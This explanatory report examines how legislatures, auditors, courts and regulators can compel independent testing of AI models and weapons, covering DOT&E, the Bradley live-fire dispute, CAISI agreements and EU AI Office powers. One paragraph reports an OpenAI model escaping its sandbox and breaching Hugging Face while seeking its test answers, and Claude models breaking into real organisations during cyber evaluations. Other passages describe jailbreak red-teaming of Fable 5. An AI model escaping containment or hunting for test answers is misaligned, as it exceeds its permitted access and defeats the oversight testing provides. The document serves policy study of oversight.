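# How outside bodies can compel independent testing of AI systems

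## Who tests a system, and what it means to compel a test

Compelled testing means that the developer or owner of a system must let somebody else test it or face a legal, financial or political penalty. The systems covered here are AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, and weapons and government software that contain AI. The demand comes from an outside body, meaning anyone outside the chain of command of the developer or of the agency that owns the system: a legislature, a state auditor, a regulator, a court, or a party to a lawsuit.

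Independent testing is ordinary in other industries. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh cite independent crash tests for cars and the rule that a drug company cannot certify its own drug as safe and effective. They write that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outside vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since government institutes now test many models before release, but in the United States they do so only if the developer agrees.

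### Who runs the tests now

The developer has the model before anyone else and runs its own evaluations during training and before release. It may then hire an outside firm to test the model. In September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, signed a White House accord under which the companies are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission external assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports. Indian Defense News reported in *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) that the commitment is voluntary and "morally binding". An assessor picked by the company may be skilled and honest, but it depends on the company for its fee and next year's contract. It is therefore not an independent evaluator, meaning a tester whose pay, appointment and future work depend on neither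 the result nor the party under test.

The armed service that will use a weapon normally runs the decisive trial, through a body such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. The service has usually spent years asking for the weapon, which makes it hard for the service to judge the weapon impartially. As a check on the services, Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, a civilian inside the Pentagon whom the Senate must confirm. The Director's office approves the plans for testing major weapons, sends observers, reads the data, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works.

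By law the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons but not of the Secretary of Defense. The president can remove the Director but must give Congress the reasons. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year. Its staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they now each had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also thought troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, as GAO recorded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

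Government institutes do some of the comparable work for AI models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its tasks, according to NIST's page on the center, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, but had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to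 let US government test AI models*. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Both countries belong to a ten-member international network on AI evaluation, which published its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A test of a language model can resemble a written exam. The company Scale AI built DualChem with CAISI and published it in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions on topics such as synthesis procedures, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered correctly about half the time, while the best model did so about two-thirds of the time. The models also usually answered questions that they had themselves flagged as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI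 benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI lacks. It is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which customers can use for many purposes. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct faults. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

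### Tests and audits

Companies and officials often use "test", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably. A test means running the system itself and measuring what it does. An audit means checking records and conduct against a law or a published framework. An audit may include a test, but very often does not.

GAO mostly conducts audits. According to GAO's (2025) account of its own role, about 95 percent of its work comes from congressional mandates and requests, although Congress does not tell it how to do the work or what to find. For its 2026 report on DOT&E, GAO examined staffing data, read documents and interviewed officials. These methods could show whether DOT&E still had enough people, which was GAO's question, but not whether a missile hits its target.

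An audit can therefore pass a system that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to write a risk assessment before each release, have a senior officer sign it, and keep a log of incidents. The auditor finds all the documents in order and reports that the developer has complied. But the engineers who wrote the risk assessment may have relied on the scores of last year's model or the design of the new one, without anyone trying the new model on the dangerous task. The auditor would still be correct, because the framework did not require a test.

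Congress has closed this gap for major weapons. They must undergo an operational test before full production, and under the U.S. Code an assessment does not count as one if it is based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation, or an analysis of requirements, engineering proposals, design specifications and other programme documents.

Records can show whether the tested version is the one customers have, and whether the developer withheld an unfavourable result from an earlier test. The European procedure begins with requests for records. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model safety and independent external evaluations. A provider can answer such a request without having its model tested, but if the answers are insufficient, the Office may go on to evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's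 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### How insiders dismiss a test

Insiders sometimes deny that a test is needed at all. In the 1980s the US Army resisted firing live anti-tank weapons at the Bradley, its armoured troop carrier, with fuel and ammunition on board. Insiders can also avoid tests less openly, by choosing a procedure that requires fewer of them. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast route that bypasses some of the usual steps in buying a weapon, and DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. Congress apparently took the general problem seriously, since DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to monitor more of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

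Insiders may also accept the test but dispute its result. For example, a service whose drone missed its targets might reply, perhaps correctly, that the testers had loaded last year's software. American law gives the services a formal way to raise such objections. DOT&E must ask the military departments for comments on its annual report and print them as an appendix. Each department may also send Congress its own report of objections within 45 days. The Director can publish without comments that come late, so a department cannot delay the report by withholding them.

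Officials can also reject a system that outsiders think deserves a fair trial. In the early 1950s the maker of AD-X2, a powder for reviving car batteries, complained that government scientists had condemned it without testing it properly. In a case like this, the seller wants the test and the officials are sceptical. A power to compel testing has to work here too, which is a reason to settle the method and the tester before anyone knows whom the result will favour.

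### What an outside body has to obtain

Suppose a state benefits agency uses a model to screen applications for fraud and sends those with high scores to investigators. Lawyers for the applicants suspect that the model is far more likely to flag people who have recently moved house, whether or not they have done anything wrong. They ask to test it, but the agency replies that the vendor has already validated the model and no further testing is needed.

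To compel a test, the lawyers need the agency to lose something if it refuses, and they cannot impose that loss themselves. The legislature can, by forbidding the agency to spend next year's money on the model until a test has taken place, and a court may be able to if an applicant sues. CAISI is in a similar position to the lawyers when it deals with AI developers. It has skilled testers and, as long as its agreements last, access to unreleased models, but a company can withdraw without breaking any law.

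The testers then need enough access to the system to run a real trial. The vendor's accuracy figure or a demonstration is not enough. They have to send some thousands of made-up applications through the version now in use, with the agency's actual cut-off score, and see which ones it flags. They also have to know that nobody adjusted the model the week before. For comparison, the Director of DOT&E may by law see any Pentagon records and data that the Director considers necessary, and may place observers at both the preparation for a test and the test itself. For major programmes, the Director also decides how many copies of the weapon the Pentagon must buy for testing, so that a service cannot limit the trial by supplying only one.

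The evaluator has to be independent. The lawyers gain little if the agency hires the vendor's usual consultant. It would be better for the state auditor to choose a university laboratory and pay it from the auditor's own budget. No employee of the contractor may take part in the operational test of a major weapon, except in work that the contractor's people would also do in combat, such as maintenance. DOT&E may not take advice on testing a system from a firm that helped to develop it, unless the Director states in writing why the firm will be impartial. The Pentagon's Inspector General reviews every such waiver. For AI, Garcia and Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists propose a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to developers, so that no developer picks its own.

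Last, the result must have consequences. In the invented case the legislature could provide in advance that the agency must switch the model off if it flags honest applicants who have moved house more than, say, one and a half times as often as honest applicants who have not. Without such a rule the agency can host the test and ignore the result. Recommendations are weak because agencies can reject them. When GAO made 13 on weapons testing in December 2025, the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Even the law on major weapons requires only that DOT&E report before full production begins, not that the report be favourable. In Europe the AI Office can impose heavier consequences, including fines. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam told Help Net Security, for *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that he expects an order to stop using a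 system until its owner can prove compliance would hurt companies more than a fine.

### Why insiders resist

Some of the resistance is reasonable. Tests cost money, and for major weapons the money comes out of the weapon's own budget, so a programme manager who agrees to a longer trial has less left to fix the problems it finds. Tests also take time, and troops go without the weapons in the meantime. According to a GAO report summarised in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), problems with testing are part of the reason the Pentagon has not met its goal of developing weapons quickly. GAO wanted the Pentagon to change how it tests, by having testers help plan a purchase from the start and test repeatedly as the design develops, partly on "digital twins", which are software replicas of the real system.

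Secrecy is a harder problem because both sides have secrets. A service has classified performance data. An AI developer has its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The testers need to keep their questions hidden. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, after which a high score proves little. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* cites White House budget office guidance that agencies evaluating an AI product independently should use data the vendor cannot access. This is sound practice, but a developer that has never seen the questions will have trouble proving any errors in the marking.

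Tests can also be badly designed, sometimes dangerously. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Help Net Security reported that an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to its test. A model that finds the answers also ruins the test as a measurement. Outsiders had not forced the companies to run these tests, but a developer can fairly ask whether an outside tester who knows less about the model would contain it any better.

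The bad reasons for refusing a test are simpler. A vendor can lose its contract, and an official a promotion, if the system fails. People with those worries will also cite cost, delay and secrecy, so outsiders have trouble telling their objections from legitimate ones. It helps to offer a test that meets the stated objection, because an agency that still refuses has some other reason. If the benefits agency says that applicants' files are confidential, the laboratory can use invented applicants. If it says that the test will slow down payments, the laboratory can run a copy of the model at the weekend.

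## What voluntary evaluation of AI models delivers and where it stops

The largest American AI developers have mostly agreed when the US government asked to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, which meant that every major American lab was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware.

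### How a voluntary test works

A test starts with an agreement between the company and the institute. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the 2026 agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period, a list of required tests or a duty to publish the results.

The company then gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will usually refuse to write software that breaks into a power company's network. A tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model could write that software for a user who found a way around it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

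Testers can also attack a model's safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, on 9 June 2026. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past its protections against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic gave only the total hours, so outsiders cannot tell how many the governments contributed.

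Evaluators differ in how much they publish. The British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of its expert-level cyber tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue*. METR, a non-profit with early access to OpenAI and Anthropic models, also publishes its findings. American agencies can publish less, because the executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark and nondisclosure terms that protect the developer.

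If the testers find a problem, they tell the company, which decides whether to repair the model, postpone the release or go ahead. NIST calls the outcome "voluntary product improvements".

The repair of Fable 5's safeguards was a technical success. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's count, it stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is the company's summary of its examiner's opinion, which is weaker evidence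 than a report by the examiner that describes the method and the failures. The government had meanwhile forced the model off the market, which gave Anthropic an unusual reason to hurry.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and officials had been considering some kind of vetting since at least the spring. An early unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory. A draft that Trump walked away from in May had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

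The signed order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

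Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before the partners get it has complied with the order. The period ends when the partners receive the model, but that may be some time before the public does, and the testers could have longer if the developer lets them continue. The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify, even if the government wanted to test it.

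Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one anyway without an existing statute to rely on or a new law from Congress. The order cites no such statute. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so an outsider who thinks the agencies have skipped a test or done it badly cannot use the order to sue them.

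The agencies finished the framework in early August, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it requires the government to keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and that officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Those versions are more likely to match what customers will get, but testing them so late leaves less time to fix any problems.

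The framework covers closed models, which users reach through the company's own service, but not open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This seems the wrong way round for safety testing, because a company can switch off a closed model when somebody finds a serious fault, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already copied. According to Axios's sources, the framework also doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

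### Europe's wait for Mythos

European officials had been trying to get a model from Anthropic since the spring. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations so they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. The only named recipient outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). European authorities did not get access. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks to prepare quickly for attacks using Mythos and said their lack of access was no excuse for waiting.

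In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was too early to speculate about access to Anthropic's model, Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, he avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything at that stage. The Commission had not decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no specifics about how they would keep it secure.

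Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May, and they spent the summer negotiating its type and scope. According to Info.sk, they had yet to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. In June, the US government complicated the negotiations by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five weeks earlier, the AI Office had gained the legal power to demand access to models, which may have helped.

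By the time ENISA began testing, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not share with the agency. The British institute did not get that version either, according to a person quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A tester without a legal right to access has to ask again for each version, and companies now release new ones every few months.

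OpenAI's offer did make the wait less harmful. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at cyber tasks, as the British scores suggest, European testers could learn from OpenAI's model roughly what attackers might soon be able to do, though not whether Anthropic's safeguards worked. Rivalry between companies may also give a regulator some leverage, and Regnier called OpenAI's offer "an ideal outcome" for the talks with Anthropic. But OpenAI had its own reasons for making it. Raconteur pointed out that the EU was then deciding whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

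### How well companies keep their promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The first was to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance by turning the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company does external red-teaming. They looked for answers in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

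The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places with at least 60 percent each. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Apple signed in July 2024 and so had less than six months to show anything, and some of the companies hardly develop models. The method can also overstate a company's performance, since a yes-or-no question about external red-teaming doesn't record how long the outside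 testers had access to the model.

The study is more convincing on how the commitments were designed. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to determine what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence is sufficient to show they have been kept, and suggested that companies report after six months on what they have done.

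The commitments of the first seven companies to sign also covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. A company could release a slightly weaker model without any outside test and not break its commitment. The 2026 framework has a similar gap, because it will probably not cover many companies with less advanced systems.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary testing is quick to set up. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that labs share models with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response without any new law. A statute might take years, and its definitions could be out of date by the time it took effect.

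The government is also short of qualified evaluators. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Outside testers will often need the developer's engineers to get the best performance out of a model, and those engineers help more readily when the company's lawyers are not worried about a fine. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington during CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6. Anthropic has promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators and a significant amount of computing power for their tests.

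Voluntary evaluation also benefits companies. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. An AI company knows its model but may not know what foreign intelligence services are trying to do with it. Wang and colleagues criticise voluntary measures but accept that such measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk.

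Supporters also fear that politicians would misuse a compulsory system. The James Madison Institute warned that later administrations would inevitably use a regulatory choke point as a political tool. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had the same worry even about the voluntary order, because it gives officials a say in who gets models early. The worry had some basis, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

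Speed and the shortage of experts are good reasons to start with voluntary tests. The need for cooperation is a weaker reason, because a law can require access and still leave engineers free to help. Depending on labs' goodwill also threatens testers' independence. Hatheway notes that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government rather than as an independent evaluator, and that METR receives computing credits from labs it works with. A tester who needs an invitation to see a lab's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Organisations without a relationship with the labs often do not get full access.

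### When a developer says no

If a developer does not agree, a government with little leverage can only keep negotiating, as the Commission did for most of 2026. The US government had more leverage and used it against Anthropic in June.

The administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to an Axios report cited by the Miami Herald. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) recounts that on 12 June, three days after the release, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). That afternoon the government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those in the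 United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had not refused a test. The disagreement was over whether the model should be on sale. The voluntary arrangements had no way to settle that, so the government used its export control powers. It acted after learning of Amazon's findings and did not explain the security concern in detail in its letter to Anthropic. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but the comparison is simple and anyone with access to the models could repeat it. Requiring this comparison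 before the government acted might have prevented the 18-day shutdown or shown that it was justified.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was more accommodating. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval. After CAISI did more testing, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light", according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". But Lutnick had written that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's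 Fable 5* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". This is probably right for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic suffer for resisting, so the additional testing was close to compulsory even though no law required it. But officials could apply this pressure to one company and spare another. They published no standard that a model had to meet, and nobody outside the administration could have used the same pressure to get a test of a model that officials liked.

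On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress has not passed a law creating such a process, though members have introduced bills that would require a review before release.

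## Laws that forbid production or release until a system is tested

A test gate is a rule that bars production, release or use of a system until a specified test or review is complete. It makes the developer wait for the testers to finish, rather than leaving the testers to wait for access as they do under a voluntary agreement. Congress has imposed gates on major weapons since the 1980s, and that history shows how the armed services operate under such a rule and how a Secretary of Defense can weaken it without changing its text.

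### Operational tests before full production

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create DOT&E. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth (2026), Senator Warren's office traces the vote to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and to failed tests of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. The Army wanted the gun to protect its armoured columns from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and ordered it into production in 1982 while it still had serious faults. More realistic trials followed in 1985, three years after the production order, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then cancelled the gun because he judged it too small an improvement on existing weapons to justify further cost. By then the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

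Congress enacted a general rule in 1986 and gave it its own section of the U.S. Code in 1989. A major weapon programme may not go beyond "low-rate initial production" until it has completed its initial operational test. Until then, the manufacturer may make a limited number of weapons to supply the test, set up the production line, and raise output gradually towards the full rate. The definition is looser for warships and military satellites, where the low rate is the minimum needed to preserve the production base, so most of a six-ship class could be built before the test is complete.

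Suppose the Army wants 3,000 armoured robots and builds the first 200 in low-rate production. The Director of DOT&E must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before the Army's testers can run the trial. After the trial, the Director reports the results to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress. The Secretary can attach comments but cannot edit the report the committees receive. The Pentagon may not make the final decision to build the other 2,800 robots until the committees have the report.

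The Pentagon may, however, send the first 200 to a war before the full-production decision. If it decides to use a weapon that early, the Director must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards, but the troops don't have to wait for the report. This provision reduces the need for a general waiver for a service that needs a weapon urgently, which the section doesn't include. Since the law sets no pass mark, it guarantees only that a realistic test takes place and that Congress learns the result before most of the money is spent.

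### The Bradley Fighting Vehicle

The Bradley carries infantry (M2) or scouts (M3) into battle. Its hull is largely aluminium, and its crew sit close to fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. The Army designed the armour to stop heavy machine-gun fire and shell fragments. Everyone knew that an anti-tank weapon could penetrate it, and the dispute was about what would then happen to the people inside.

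James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the staff of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, asked the Army to load Bradley fighting vehicles with fuel and live ammunition, as in combat, and fire Soviet anti-tank weapons at them. He wanted the hits spread more or less at random over the vehicle, as they would be in battle. The Pentagon set up a joint live-fire programme in 1984, largely at his urging, and the Bradley was one of its first subjects.

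The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland disagreed with him about how to test. Its engineers preferred to start with small, controlled shots at pieces of armour, components and partly loaded vehicles. They would measure the fragments and pressure from each shot, then use the data in computer models to estimate the damage from thousands of possible hits. They had good reasons. When a Bradley explodes, the Army loses the vehicle, and the fire destroys much of the evidence about which fragment would have hit whom. Nobody can afford enough full-scale explosions to cover every angle and every weapon. The engineers also thought it wasteful to fire a weapon at a vehicle when they already knew the weapon would defeat it.

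Burton thought the Army was avoiding a result it did not want Congress to see. In his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), he accused the Army of arranging the shots to spare the vehicle, for example by using water instead of fuel and Romanian rockets with weaker warheads than the Soviet ones. He was a party to the dispute, so his account needs independent support.

At the request of Congress, GAO reviewed the first phase of the tests. *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) concluded that they did not give a realistic picture of the M3's vulnerability or of the casualties to expect in combat. The Army had collected too little information to judge either. The Army's report gave no figures for expected casualties or for "catastrophic kills", meaning hits that destroy the vehicle completely. The Army had also set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable.

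GAO then compared the Pentagon's report to Congress with the evaluation by the official who had monitored the tests, evidently Burton. He had found that most anti-armour weapons did considerable damage and that the ammunition on board would be a major hazard to the crew. He said the Army had avoided losing a vehicle by aiming away from the critical areas. He also warned about the burst of burning metal when a warhead pierces aluminium, and about halon, the gas in the fire extinguishers. His main measure was casualties per shot rather than damage to the vehicle. The choice matters because a missile can kill four soldiers and leave a Bradley that mechanics can repair in a week.

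GAO did partly agree with the Army about using models. It thought the first phase had provided some insight, but that a proper assessment also needed critical data from the Army's vulnerability models. It recommended that the report on the second phase combine the models with live fire, using more up-to-date substitutes for enemy weapons and enough of them to answer the questions about the Bradley. GAO later recorded that the Pentagon had included such an evaluation, along with vulnerability data on both versions of the vehicle. Combining the two methods seems the right way to settle the argument, because a model can cover shots that nobody has fired, but only full-scale shots can reveal that the model has left something out, such as ammunition that sets off the ammunition next to it.

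The remaining problem was timing. GAO warned that the Army would have bought about 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys, nearly three quarters, before the testing ended. If the tests exposed a bad design, the Army would have to rebuild thousands of vehicles or send soldiers to war in them as they were. Later Bradleys got more armour and a lining to catch fragments inside the hull. Burton, who retired in 1986 rather than accept a transfer, had been able to argue about the tests and tell Congress about them, but he had no power to hold up production until the Army did them properly.

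### The live-fire law

Congress passed the live-fire law in October 1986. Its original wording, given in the National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation*, bars the vehicles and weapons it covers from going beyond low-rate production until "realistic survivability testing" is complete. For munitions and missiles, the required test is of lethality against targets in combat condition.

Several definitions in today's U.S. Code seem written in response to the Army's handling of the Bradley. Survivability testing means firing munitions that the enemy is likely to use, or similar ones, at a system "configured for combat". The system must be loaded with all the dangerous materials it normally carries, including everything flammable or explosive, so a vehicle with water in its fuel tanks would not qualify. The tests must focus primarily on casualties among users, and must come early enough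 for engineers to correct a design fault before full production begins.

The definitions do not specify how many shots to fire or where on the vehicle to aim, which was one of the complaints in 1986. A service could still load a vehicle with live ammunition and then aim away from the ammunition.

The law also covered only decisions to enter full production after 31 May 1987, so it did not apply to a vehicle that the Army was already buying by the thousand. In December 1987 Congress extended it to upgrades that the Secretary of Defense decides are likely to significantly affect a system's survivability or lethality. Two years later Congress also required production to wait until its defence committees had received a report on the test results.

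The Secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". He normally has to do so before the system enters full development, so he can't base the decision on early test results. He must also explain how he will evaluate the system instead. One permitted alternative, which Congress added in 1994, is to fire at components and subassemblies and combine the results with modelling and combat data. This is close to what the Army's laboratory wanted for the Bradley. In time of war or mobilisation, the President may suspend any part of the live-fire section.

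These exceptions are reasonable. Destroying a very expensive aircraft to learn how it burns may not be worth the price, and a certificate to Congress at least exposes the Secretary to questions. But the live-fire section relies on the Secretary more than the operational-test section does, because he both issues the waivers and signs the report to Congress.

### How the Pentagon weakened its own gate

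Both laws were still in force when Secretary Hegseth reorganised DOT&E. On 27 May 2025 he ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The order cut the authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, abolished all but one of the senior executive positions and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times. The number of posts later rose to 45, but some areas recovered more than others. According to GAO, land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 posts to four and had five in January 2026, while the cyber programme fell from ten to five and then rose to nine.

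The damage went beyond the loss of staff. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell a general that his test plan was inadequate, but more junior staff took over their role. GAO found that ending the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that manages the Pentagon's test data, disrupted access to those data for about two months. Officials also had less secure office space for work on classified programmes.

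The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the four years before. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts. Some programmes had finished testing or merged, the Pentagon had cancelled others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. Losing most of its staff gave the office a strong reason to decide that, but GAO did not say how many programmes it removed as no longer needing oversight.

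The middle tier of acquisition, the fast route for buying weapons, is probably the larger gap. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. These programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, so the Director can legally leave them off the list. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of them.

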